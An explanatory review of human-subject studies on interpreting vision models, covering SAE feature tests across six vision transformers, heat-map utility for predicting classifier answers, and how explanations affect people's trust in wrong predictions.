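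These scores also come from the easiest version of the test, in which the new photographs are the most extreme ones. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. The participants had apparently learned what a unit's strongest examples have in common rather than what it responds to in general. A language model makes a similar mistake when it sees three lizards on branches and labels the feature "lizard".

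### Right answers without understanding

People can also pass a forced-choice test by elimination. If the pictures that least activate a unit all show corn, and one of the new photographs does too, the participant can choose the other one without knowing what the unit responds to.

Colin and colleagues measured this effect in a 2026 study. They replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking, which contain almost no information about what activates it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both reliably above 50%. Borowski and colleagues could not have detected this effect with their condition without examples, because it also removed the least activating pictures.

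The shortcut helps more with some networks than with others, so raw scores are a poor basis for comparing them. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order: ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline, and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve. As a share of the distance from baseline to a perfect score, the two are nearly tied, at 23/40 = 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 0.57 for ViT-B/32. The control experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust small differences between networks, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

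### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that can't be solved by elimination. They tested six vision transformers, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract features from each network's last layer. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained to classify labelled pictures. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models trained on much broader data.

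To choose comparable features, the researchers used the same 559 photographs for every network and selected the three features that mattered most for classifying each photograph. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps showing where it was active in those photographs. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

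In the locating task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The score compares the clicked pixel with the rest of that photograph's heat map. Let p be the fraction of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and m the fraction that are no hotter than the map's average. The score is

s = 0.5 p/m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

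Suppose 80% of the pixels are no hotter than average, so m = 0.8. A click with p = 0.95 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875, and a click with p = 0.6 scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but that is the score for clicking on a pixel of average heat. Someone who clicks at random will average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.35 in this example. Heat maps with a small hot spot usually have a high m, so the scoring probably underrates networks with concentrated features slightly. A person who just clicks on the main object will do fairly well whenever the feature is on it.

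In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average similarity, measured with CLIP, between the description and small crops around the most active spot in each of the nine photographs. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, with chance at 0.19. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model that compares sentences.

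| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on the three measures of understanding, although all five models are about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were. A survey asking only whether the features made sense would have ranked DINOv2 first.

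Rescoring the same clicks with a different method of making heat maps reduced ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4 and put ViT-S below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind the rest. The plausibility results were more robust. When six other models judged the descriptions in place of CLIP, ViT-B always came first among the five networks of its size, and SigLIP always came last.

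### Which networks were easier to understand

Colin and colleagues next looked for properties of the networks that went along with these scores. One was locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the picture. They measured it with the Hoyer index of the heat map x, which has n pixels:

H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1).

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a map with four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (2 − 1)/1 = 1, the maximum, and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (2 − 2)/1 = 0.

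The table shows how strongly each property correlated with the three measures of understanding across the six networks.

| Property of the network | Locating | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Match with people on THINGS | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Match with people on coarse triplets in Levels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match with people on fine triplets in Levels | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
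| Match with people on fine visual similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Dividing scenes into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling which patches belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

Only the correlations in the top two rows are statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that features are easier to understand when they are local and when the network groups things into the same broad categories as people. Both ideas are plausible. A small hot spot gives people something definite to look at, but when a feature is active over half the picture, they have to guess what those regions share. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and people located its features better than DINOv2's.

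### Why six networks are not enough

With only six networks, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.81 and 0.81. The researchers say people's understanding of a network's features is unrelated to its task performance, but the correlations between understanding and performance on ImageNet and on dividing up scenes are all moderately or strongly negative. A larger study could easily find that networks better at these tasks have features that are harder to understand.

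The table also contains 27 correlations, so a few could be significant by chance. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility remains significant after dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 27. Colin and colleagues describe these as rank correlations, but six networks can't have a rank correlation of 0.91 unless some of them tie (the nearest possible values are 0.89 and 0.94). Some of the figures are therefore probably ordinary correlations, which one or two networks with extreme values can change a lot.

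Locality has the strongest support, but the evidence is not fully independent, because the researchers computed locality from the same kind of heat maps that they showed to participants and used to score the clicks. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood it. They used the forced-choice test and studied single units instead of SAE features, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But locality may distinguish these six networks without being the reason people understand a feature.

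The link with broad categories has a more serious problem, because two studies rank four of the six networks in exactly opposite orders. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' results for coarse triplets, DINOv2 agreed with people most, followed by SigLIP, ViT-S and ViT-B. Colin and colleagues' locating task reverses that order. The networks have the same names in both studies, but the studies may have used different versions or measured similarity differently. Until someone explains the reversal, it would be unwise to assume that agreement with people on broad categories makes features easier to understand.

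The SAEs could also have produced some of the differences. They reproduced only about 71% of the variation in the representations of ViT-S and ViT-B, compared with 90% for SigLIP. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between this percentage and plausibility is −0.94, nearly as strong as the correlation for locality. Perhaps the SAEs for ViT-S and ViT-B captured the simpler features and missed many that are hard to describe. Colin and colleagues reply that the percentages for these two networks were almost the same, yet people located ViT-B's features 5.7 points better than ViT-S's. Differences in reconstruction therefore can't explain everything, but they may explain part of the gap between the two classifiers and the foundation models.

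They also checked whether the results depended on features that a second SAE would not find. Only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in another SAE, but restricting the analysis to matched features changed each network's locating score by at most 3.3 points. The size of the SAEs is a more basic concern. Each had thousands of features, and Klotz and colleagues found that large dictionaries can respond less reliably to edited pictures. People may therefore understand an SAE feature even when it is a poor guide to the network itself.

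The choice of features probably favoured the two classifiers, ViT-S and ViT-B, because every feature in the test was important for assigning ImageNet labels, the task they were trained on. DINOv2 may have understandable features for judging depth or texture that the test left out. The study also covers only the last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues found that later layers were easier to understand than early ones in their two CLIP networks, but saw no clear pattern in most of the others, so a comparison of earlier layers could give a different result.

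### Networks trained on human judgments

None of the six networks had learned from human similarity judgments. Colin and colleagues knew of no earlier study that tested whether agreement with people makes features easier to understand. They suggest training on odd-one-out judgments only as a promising direction, and it seems nobody has yet tested how well people understand the features of a network trained this way.

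To test whether broad categories matter, researchers could train SAEs on the same network before and after AligNet training and run the locating and describing tasks on each version. If they do matter, people should find both ViT-B and DINOv2 easier to understand after the training. ViT-B should probably improve more, because AligNet improved its agreement on coarse triplets much more than DINOv2's. Networks trained on a few coarse labels would be another good test.

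There are reasons to doubt that the features would improve. AligNet's objective depends only on similarities, which don't determine the individual features. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that networks with more human-like decisions were no easier to understand, though they measured classification mistakes, not similarity.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested a related kind of training, using a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny adversarial changes, which should make it rely less on patterns that people can't see. People did clearly better with its synthetic pictures than with the ordinary version's, but photographs still helped far more than synthetic pictures for both versions.

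### Predicting what a model will do

Understanding a single feature is useful only if it helps with something else. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps help people predict a classifier's answers. Its 1,150 participants studied pictures and the classifier's answers, and some also saw heat maps. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures shown without maps, because a map could have revealed the answer without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

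They score a type of heat map by its utility:

utility = accuracy of people who studied the maps / accuracy of people who studied only the answers.

The full score averages this over three rounds of learning. Another group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching regions and were unrelated to the classifier. This tested whether seeing any map made people pay more attention.

One task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. It had misclassified half of the pictures shown, so being able to recognize wolves didn't help people predict its answers. After the last round, people who had seen only the answers predicted 63% of new answers correctly, compared with 84% for those who had seen maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method. Grad-CAM had a utility of 1.34, while the unrelated maps had a utility of 0.95, which means they didn't help.

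In another task, the classifier distinguished two families of plants by their leaves. People who weren't botanists could learn something about its strategy from the best maps, which had a utility of 1.13. But none of the six methods helped when the task was telling kit foxes from red foxes, where the classifier was often wrong.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features in those parts mattered. Knowing the location is enough when the answer depends on snow in the background, but not when it depends on some detail of a fox's ears. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. However, the evidence comes from six methods on only three tasks, so any other difference between the fox task and the other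 two could produce the same pattern.

A standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which maps would be useful. The measure is how far the classifier's score falls when the pixels that a map ranks highest are removed. In the two tasks where maps helped people predict what the model would do, some of the least helpful methods were among the best by this measure.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

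People often see a model's answer with an explanation and have to decide whether to believe it. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied this in *HIVE* with 950 participants and four explanation methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree point to regions of the new picture and match them with patches of training photographs that the model rates as similar. ProtoTree arranges these comparisons in a decision tree.

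In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the answer they thought was correct. The researchers used photographs of birds and hid the species names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations. The last column of the table covers only pictures the model classified correctly.

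| | Right predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Correct answer chosen from four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

With every explanation method, participants believed more than half of the model's wrong predictions. The explanations helped least when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw Grad-CAM's maps for four possible answers found the correct one only 26.4% of the time, which is about chance.

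Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because it had no group that judged the predictions without explanations. With the species names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging. Some participants may have assumed that a computer is usually right. The results show that the explanations weren't good enough to correct this assumption.

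Explanations of the form "this part looks like that part" depend on the model's measure of similarity matching people's. ProtoTree's similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with participants' own ratings, so people often couldn't see why the model rated two patches as similar. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree, so the difficulty probably lay in the comparisons rather than the tree.

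*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE is unfair to these methods. Participants give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and these ratings can vary greatly from person to person. Participants also aren't shown how strongly each patch was activated, which the model uses to reach its answer. These problems could explain some of the low scores for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but not why people believed so many wrong predictions when they were shown heat maps.

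Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Some may have had good reasons, such as wanting to be able to check a decision afterwards. But if the explanations don't help people find mistakes, participants would be giving up accuracy for little benefit, and they would give up the most in uses where mistakes are dangerous.

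### Concepts as a second opinion

Named concepts might make a model's mistakes easier to find than heat maps do, because a person can check whether a bird has a striped chest. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, experts who saw a model's concepts but couldn't change them agreed with its answer 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Experts who could change the concepts agreed with its original answer 66% of the time and made more accurate decisions.

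By contrast, changing concepts made people without expertise agree with the model more often, but their accuracy improved only if they had been given a less accurate model. The study suggests that experts used the model as a second opinion, while non-experts may have followed it when they were unsure. Letting people change the concepts can therefore increase trust without improving decisions.

How often people agree with a model is also a limited measure of whether they trust it appropriately. If a model is right 70% of the time, someone might follow it in exactly 70% of cases and still follow it in cases where it is wrong. Looking separately at the cases where the model is wrong is more informative.

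In Bogani and colleagues' experiment on fraudulent emails, when the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw its concepts. The difference was only just statistically significant, but a useful explanation should help people judge correctly when the model is wrong.

The gain of 13 points on the emails that the model got wrong added only about 2.6 points to the overall average, because those emails were a fifth of the total. An experiment in which the model gave more wrong answers would measure the benefit more precisely, but participants might then notice that the model was unreliable and stop relying on it.
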